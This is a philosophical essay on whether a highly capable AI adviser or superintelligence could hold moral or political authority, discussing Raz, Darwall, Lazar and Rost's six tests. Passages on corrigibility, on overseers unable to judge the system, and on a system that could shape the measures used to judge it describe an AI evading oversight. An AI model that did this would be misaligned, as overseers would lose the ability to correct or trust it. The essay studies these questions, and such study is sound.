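There is a good argument for pre-emption, which here means deferring to an adviser rather than weighing its opinion against your own. If you override the adviser whenever you disagree with it, you gain nothing from having one. Weighing the two opinions instead does no better than always deferring, unless you can tell when you are especially likely to be right.

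Sometimes you can tell, because your 70 is only an average. Suppose 20 of the questions are easy and 80 are hard. You get all the easy ones right and 50 of the hard ones, while the adviser gets 18 of the easy ones and 77 of the hard ones. If you trust yourself on the easy questions and the adviser on the hard ones, you get 97, which beats always deferring. (You do have to know which questions are easy.)

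So the calculation doesn't support obeying an adviser no matter what it says. Nobody should follow an adviser that gets an easy question wrong, such as whether to sacrifice ten-year-olds, even if its advice is good on average. *Against Deference to Authority* makes a related objection to Raz. It argues that people would probably get better results from an automatic habit of obeying the state, which they could still override, than from treating the law as excluding their other reasons. Since Raz justifies authority by how well it helps people act on their reasons, he would then have to accept that the law doesn't exclude those reasons. Raz could reply that the adviser has authority only over hard questions, but people would still have to use their own judgement to decide which questions are hard.

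The calculation applies equally to advice and commands. If the adviser says "I think you should visit your father", you have as much reason to go as if it says "I order you to visit your father", because in both cases there is a 95% chance that going is right. We can use the calculation to decide when to trust someone, but we would need a further argument to show that they can create duties.

### Who keeps the score?

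To use the calculation, you have to know how reliable the adviser is. You can check a weather forecast by waiting to see whether it rains, but moral answers can't be checked that way. If you grade the adviser by your own answers, you can badly misjudge it. Suppose you are right 70 times out of 100 and the adviser is right 95 times. On average, it would agree with you only about 68 times (66.5 when you are both right and 1.5 when you are both wrong), so you would conclude that it was a worse judge than you. A flatterer that always told you what you already thought would score 100, though it would be right only 70 times.

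People can do somewhat better by testing the adviser on questions whose answers they are sure of. But an adviser that gets these right may still be bad at the hard questions, which are the ones people need help with. People can also ask the adviser for its reasons. If they then see for themselves why it is right, they no longer need to defer to it on that question.

In 2006 Raz made knowability a condition of authority. An authority's subjects must be able to know that it meets the normal justification thesis and the independence condition. They needn't have inquired, but a reasonable inquiry would have to show that it meets both. The more important the improvement that the authority offers, the more thorough the inquiry has to be. It would have to be very thorough for a machine meant to take over our moral decisions.

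Placani doubts that people can know who meets Raz's conditions. She argues that if you would do better by following someone's directives, you are justified in acting *as if* they had authority, but not in believing that they do. Raz has a fairly good answer. On his theory, meeting the conditions is normally what makes an authority legitimate, so if you know that someone meets them, you usually know that they have authority. The objection is more persuasive as a criticism of the theory itself. Perhaps Raz has explained when to treat someone as an authority, but not when they are one.

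Placani also argues that people may be unable to compare the value of getting something right with the value of deciding it for themselves. Raz admits that in such cases it may be undetermined whether someone is subject to an authority. Moral decisions differ greatly in how these values compare. When a judge decides whether an abused child should go home, it matters much more that she is right than that she made up her own mind, and it would be self-indulgent of her to ignore a better adviser. But suppose a machine tells a man that he should forgive his brother. Getting this right matters, but he would hardly be forgiving his brother if he were only following instructions.

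The remaining doubt is about "right reason", a term that Placani says Raz never fully explains. People with different values disagree about what reason requires, so they will also disagree about whether an authority has helped them follow it. A utilitarian and someone who believes in absolute rights could study the same machine's record and reach opposite conclusions.

Placani also raises a difficulty from Martin's *Judging Positivism* (2014), that checking an authority seems to conflict with obeying it. To check it, people have to keep thinking about the reasons that its directives are meant to replace. They could perhaps do both, for instance by following the directives and reviewing a sample every year. But they might review them poorly if they hadn't made a difficult moral decision for twenty years.

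Kirby asks whether an authority binds only people who believe that it meets Raz's conditions. He finds support for both answers in Raz's work, but each creates a problem. Suppose a man stubbornly refuses to believe that a superintelligence is reliable, despite excellent evidence. If belief is necessary, the superintelligence has no authority over him. If it isn't, he can be bound to obey against his own judgement. Kirby thinks Raz needs the belief condition to maintain, as he wants to, that people who obey a legitimate authority are still relying on their own judgement about whom to obey. But Kirby also thinks Raz has to give up the condition to defend governments that promote a good life among citizens with false beliefs about what is good.

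### Answering to an expert

Even if everybody knew a machine was reliable, the American philosopher Stephen Darwall would deny that this gave it authority. He thinks practical authority requires a relationship in which one party can hold the other to account. Star and Delmas quote his slogan, "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable".

In one of Darwall's examples, an alarm clock plays a recording of a voice saying, "You must get out of bed now!" You might do better if you treated this as a binding order, so the clock seems to meet the normal justification thesis. But it has no authority over you, and nobody can blame you for disobeying it. Darwall thinks the same is true if you hire a person to stand by your bed and give the order.

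Star and Delmas defend Raz. They suspect that we are reluctant to give experts authority in such cases because we rarely know what is best for another adult. So they imagine a teacher who knows everything about what is best for her student, and a student who has good grounds for believing that she does. They think she would be a genuine practical authority for him, whether or not anyone could blame him for ignoring her. (If she knew that he would be better off making his own mistakes, she would tell him to make them.) They suggest that even an alarm clock could have practical authority.

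Star and Delmas also consider the objection that a life coach has authority only because the client has hired him. A stranger who had collected the same accurate information about the client would seem to have no authority. They explain the difference by trust, since the client has good grounds for trusting the coach but would have none for trusting the stranger.

We can test this explanation by making the stranger a known expert. Suppose your new neighbour is a famous sleep researcher whose advice you know is excellent, and she tells you to be in bed by ten. You would be sensible to do it, but if you stay up late to finish a novel, you haven't failed to do something you owed to her or anyone else. So well-founded trust doesn't seem to be enough for an obligation.

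Star and Delmas can accept this, because they use "authority" broadly and don't think it always involves blame. The teacher in their example gives her student a very good reason to act. But Darwall seems right that reliability alone doesn't create a moral obligation.

Reliability can still affect duties that people already have. Darwall allows that Raz's thesis is plausible where people are already accountable for acting on the reasons in question. Suppose a hospital has a machine that detects dangerous drug combinations far more reliably than its doctors. A doctor who ignores its warning and kills a patient is to blame. The warning triggers her duty of care, but she is answerable to the patient and his family, not to the machine, and she would be just as much to blame if it had flashed a light instead of giving her an order.

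A superintelligence could do the same by giving moral advice. It might tell us that a common way of farming fish causes terrible pain that nobody had noticed. If we had excellent evidence that it was right about such things, we might well be to blame for carrying on. It could therefore change what we ought to do in many cases, even if it could not create any duties by command.

The American philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better should therefore be in charge. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) illustrates the difference with a 2016 court case. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but could not let its scores determine a sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no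 better than untrained volunteers, but even if it had predicted better than the judges, that would not have given it the right to decide how long anyone spent in prison.

Under Raz's independence condition, knowing better doesn't always give someone authority. A superintelligence might choose a better government for France than the French would, but if it is more important for them to choose for themselves, Raz can deny that the machine has authority over the choice. Estlund's point is more of a problem for Raz when people don't mind who decides. Someone may be much better than you at choosing your pension, and you may have no interest in choosing it yourself, but he still can't make it your duty to buy the one he prefers.

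### Good aims and proper authority

AI developers often say they want to align their systems with human values. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that good aims aren't enough to justify the power such systems have over people. He is mainly concerned with companies and governments that use AI, for example to rank search results or allocate welfare, but he thinks AI systems can also have power themselves. Roughly, a system has power over you if it can substantially affect you, could do otherwise, and isn't under somebody else's effective control.

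Lazar says that power raises objections even in good hands, because it can threaten people's freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. To answer these objections, the right people must hold power, use it for good ends and follow fair procedures, such as letting people understand and contest decisions.

Lazar's example is the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps could work properly only with a protocol designed by Google and Apple. The companies chose one that protected privacy but couldn't support health workers' manual tracing. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, they had no authority to make this choice for everyone, and that it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

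Lazar uses "proper authority" to mean a right to exercise power within an institution, which isn't quite Raz's subject. Google and Apple didn't order anyone to do anything. But Lazar's argument gives some reason to be wary of machines that only give advice, because shaping what people believe and want is one way of having power over them. If billions of people trusted a machine's moral advice, the machine could change laws and customs worldwide without issuing any orders. Nobody would have a duty to obey it, but people could fairly ask who had given it so much influence.

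Lazar thinks that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from those people. A superintelligence might therefore gain proper authority, as an elected mayor does, if people gave it a job through fair procedures. Its intelligence would be a good reason to choose it, but people could also choose someone else.

### Rost's six tests

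Rost asks whether a superintelligence could have even limited political authority. He imagines one whose constitution confines it to a particular job, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking that countries keep their treaties. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can override the system or shut it down, and must regularly renew its mandate. He assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

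| Test | The difficulty | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | They may be unable to follow its reasoning | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability: can people make it justify itself and penalise it? | Its overseers can't judge its explanations or its performance | Depends on technology |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody has shown how to constrain a system that capable | Depends on technology |
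| Non-domination: can people effectively contest what it does? | It is able to interfere with them at will, even if it never does | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | It can do almost everything better, so its job keeps growing | Structural, better design might help |
| Resilience: can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Too much depends on a single system | Structural, better design might help |

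A structural failure comes from the gap in ability, so it would persist however people built the system within these limits. Better institutions might help with the system's growing role and people's dependence on a single system. For example, independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate, and several superintelligences could check each other. Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination require new normative theory.

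He also expects the safeguards to fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but politicians can still question its governor and appoint a different one. These checks can work separately because politicians, with help from their own economists, can see how well the bank controls inflation. If a superintelligence's overseers can't judge its work at all, they can't use any of the checks properly.

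On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. A machine's reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to read it, which engineers might fix, and incomprehensible if people could read all of it and still not understand it. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a sufficiently diligent reader can follow it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage over us if it used only reasoning we could follow.

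That last step is doubtful, because finding an argument is often much harder than following it. Most people who can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes could not have come up with it. A superintelligence might likewise be far better than us at moral philosophy and still give us arguments we could check. Rost acknowledges that if the problem turned out to be only opacity, it would no longer require a new theory.

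### Do theories of authority assume comparable minds?

Rost's central claim is that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. John Rawls thought citizens must be able to assess the reasons for the use of political power. Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily and they can't effectively contest what he does, even if he never interferes. Raz requires people to be able to find out whether an authority serves them well. Rost says nobody has examined the assumption behind these requirements because it has always been true.

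This may be right about modern theories of government, but not about authority in general. Parents have authority over two-year-olds, who can't follow their reasoning or judge their record, and Raz says his account is meant to cover parents. The theologians and jurists from Scotus to Burlamaqui were writing about God, a ruler whose mind is nothing like ours. They disagreed about where his authority comes from, but they didn't think his superior intelligence ruled it out.

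These examples do little to support a superintelligence's claim to authority, though. Other adults can monitor parents, and many believers think they have grounds for trusting God that don't depend on checking his decisions. We might have no comparable grounds for trusting a superintelligence, and nobody else might be able to monitor it.

Raz's theory doesn't strictly need comparable minds either, because people can sometimes check an authority's results without understanding how it got them. Hardly anyone can follow everything a chess program considers, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Rost accepts that a track record can be enough when the gap in ability is moderate. But he thinks that when the gap is very large, the system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone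 without it.

These problems hardly arise in chess, but they would be serious if a superintelligence ran an economy, and worst if it gave moral commands, because it could also change the values by which people judged it. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. On that principle, people might let it run the trains long before they let it decide their moral obligations.

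Rost's claim that non-domination requires a new theory is less convincing. He says that Pettit's theory wasn't designed to explain what it would mean to contest an agent that greatly outperforms us. But if we couldn't contest a superintelligence's decisions effectively, Pettit can say that it would dominate us. That would make its rule harder to justify, but it wouldn't reveal a gap in the theory. We would need a new theory only if we were already sure that a superintelligence could rule us legitimately.

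Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by testing a being that nobody can understand against theories that require understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks, for instance, largely pass the accountability test. This shows that the tests can distinguish between ordinary institutions. But humans can understand all of these institutions, so their results don't show that a superintelligence could have passed.

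His other reply is to state openly what the tests assume and to ask whether each failure counts against the superintelligence or against the theory. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter might say that most of the failures count against the theory. But Rost points out that even they would need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones without relying on the superintelligence's opinion.
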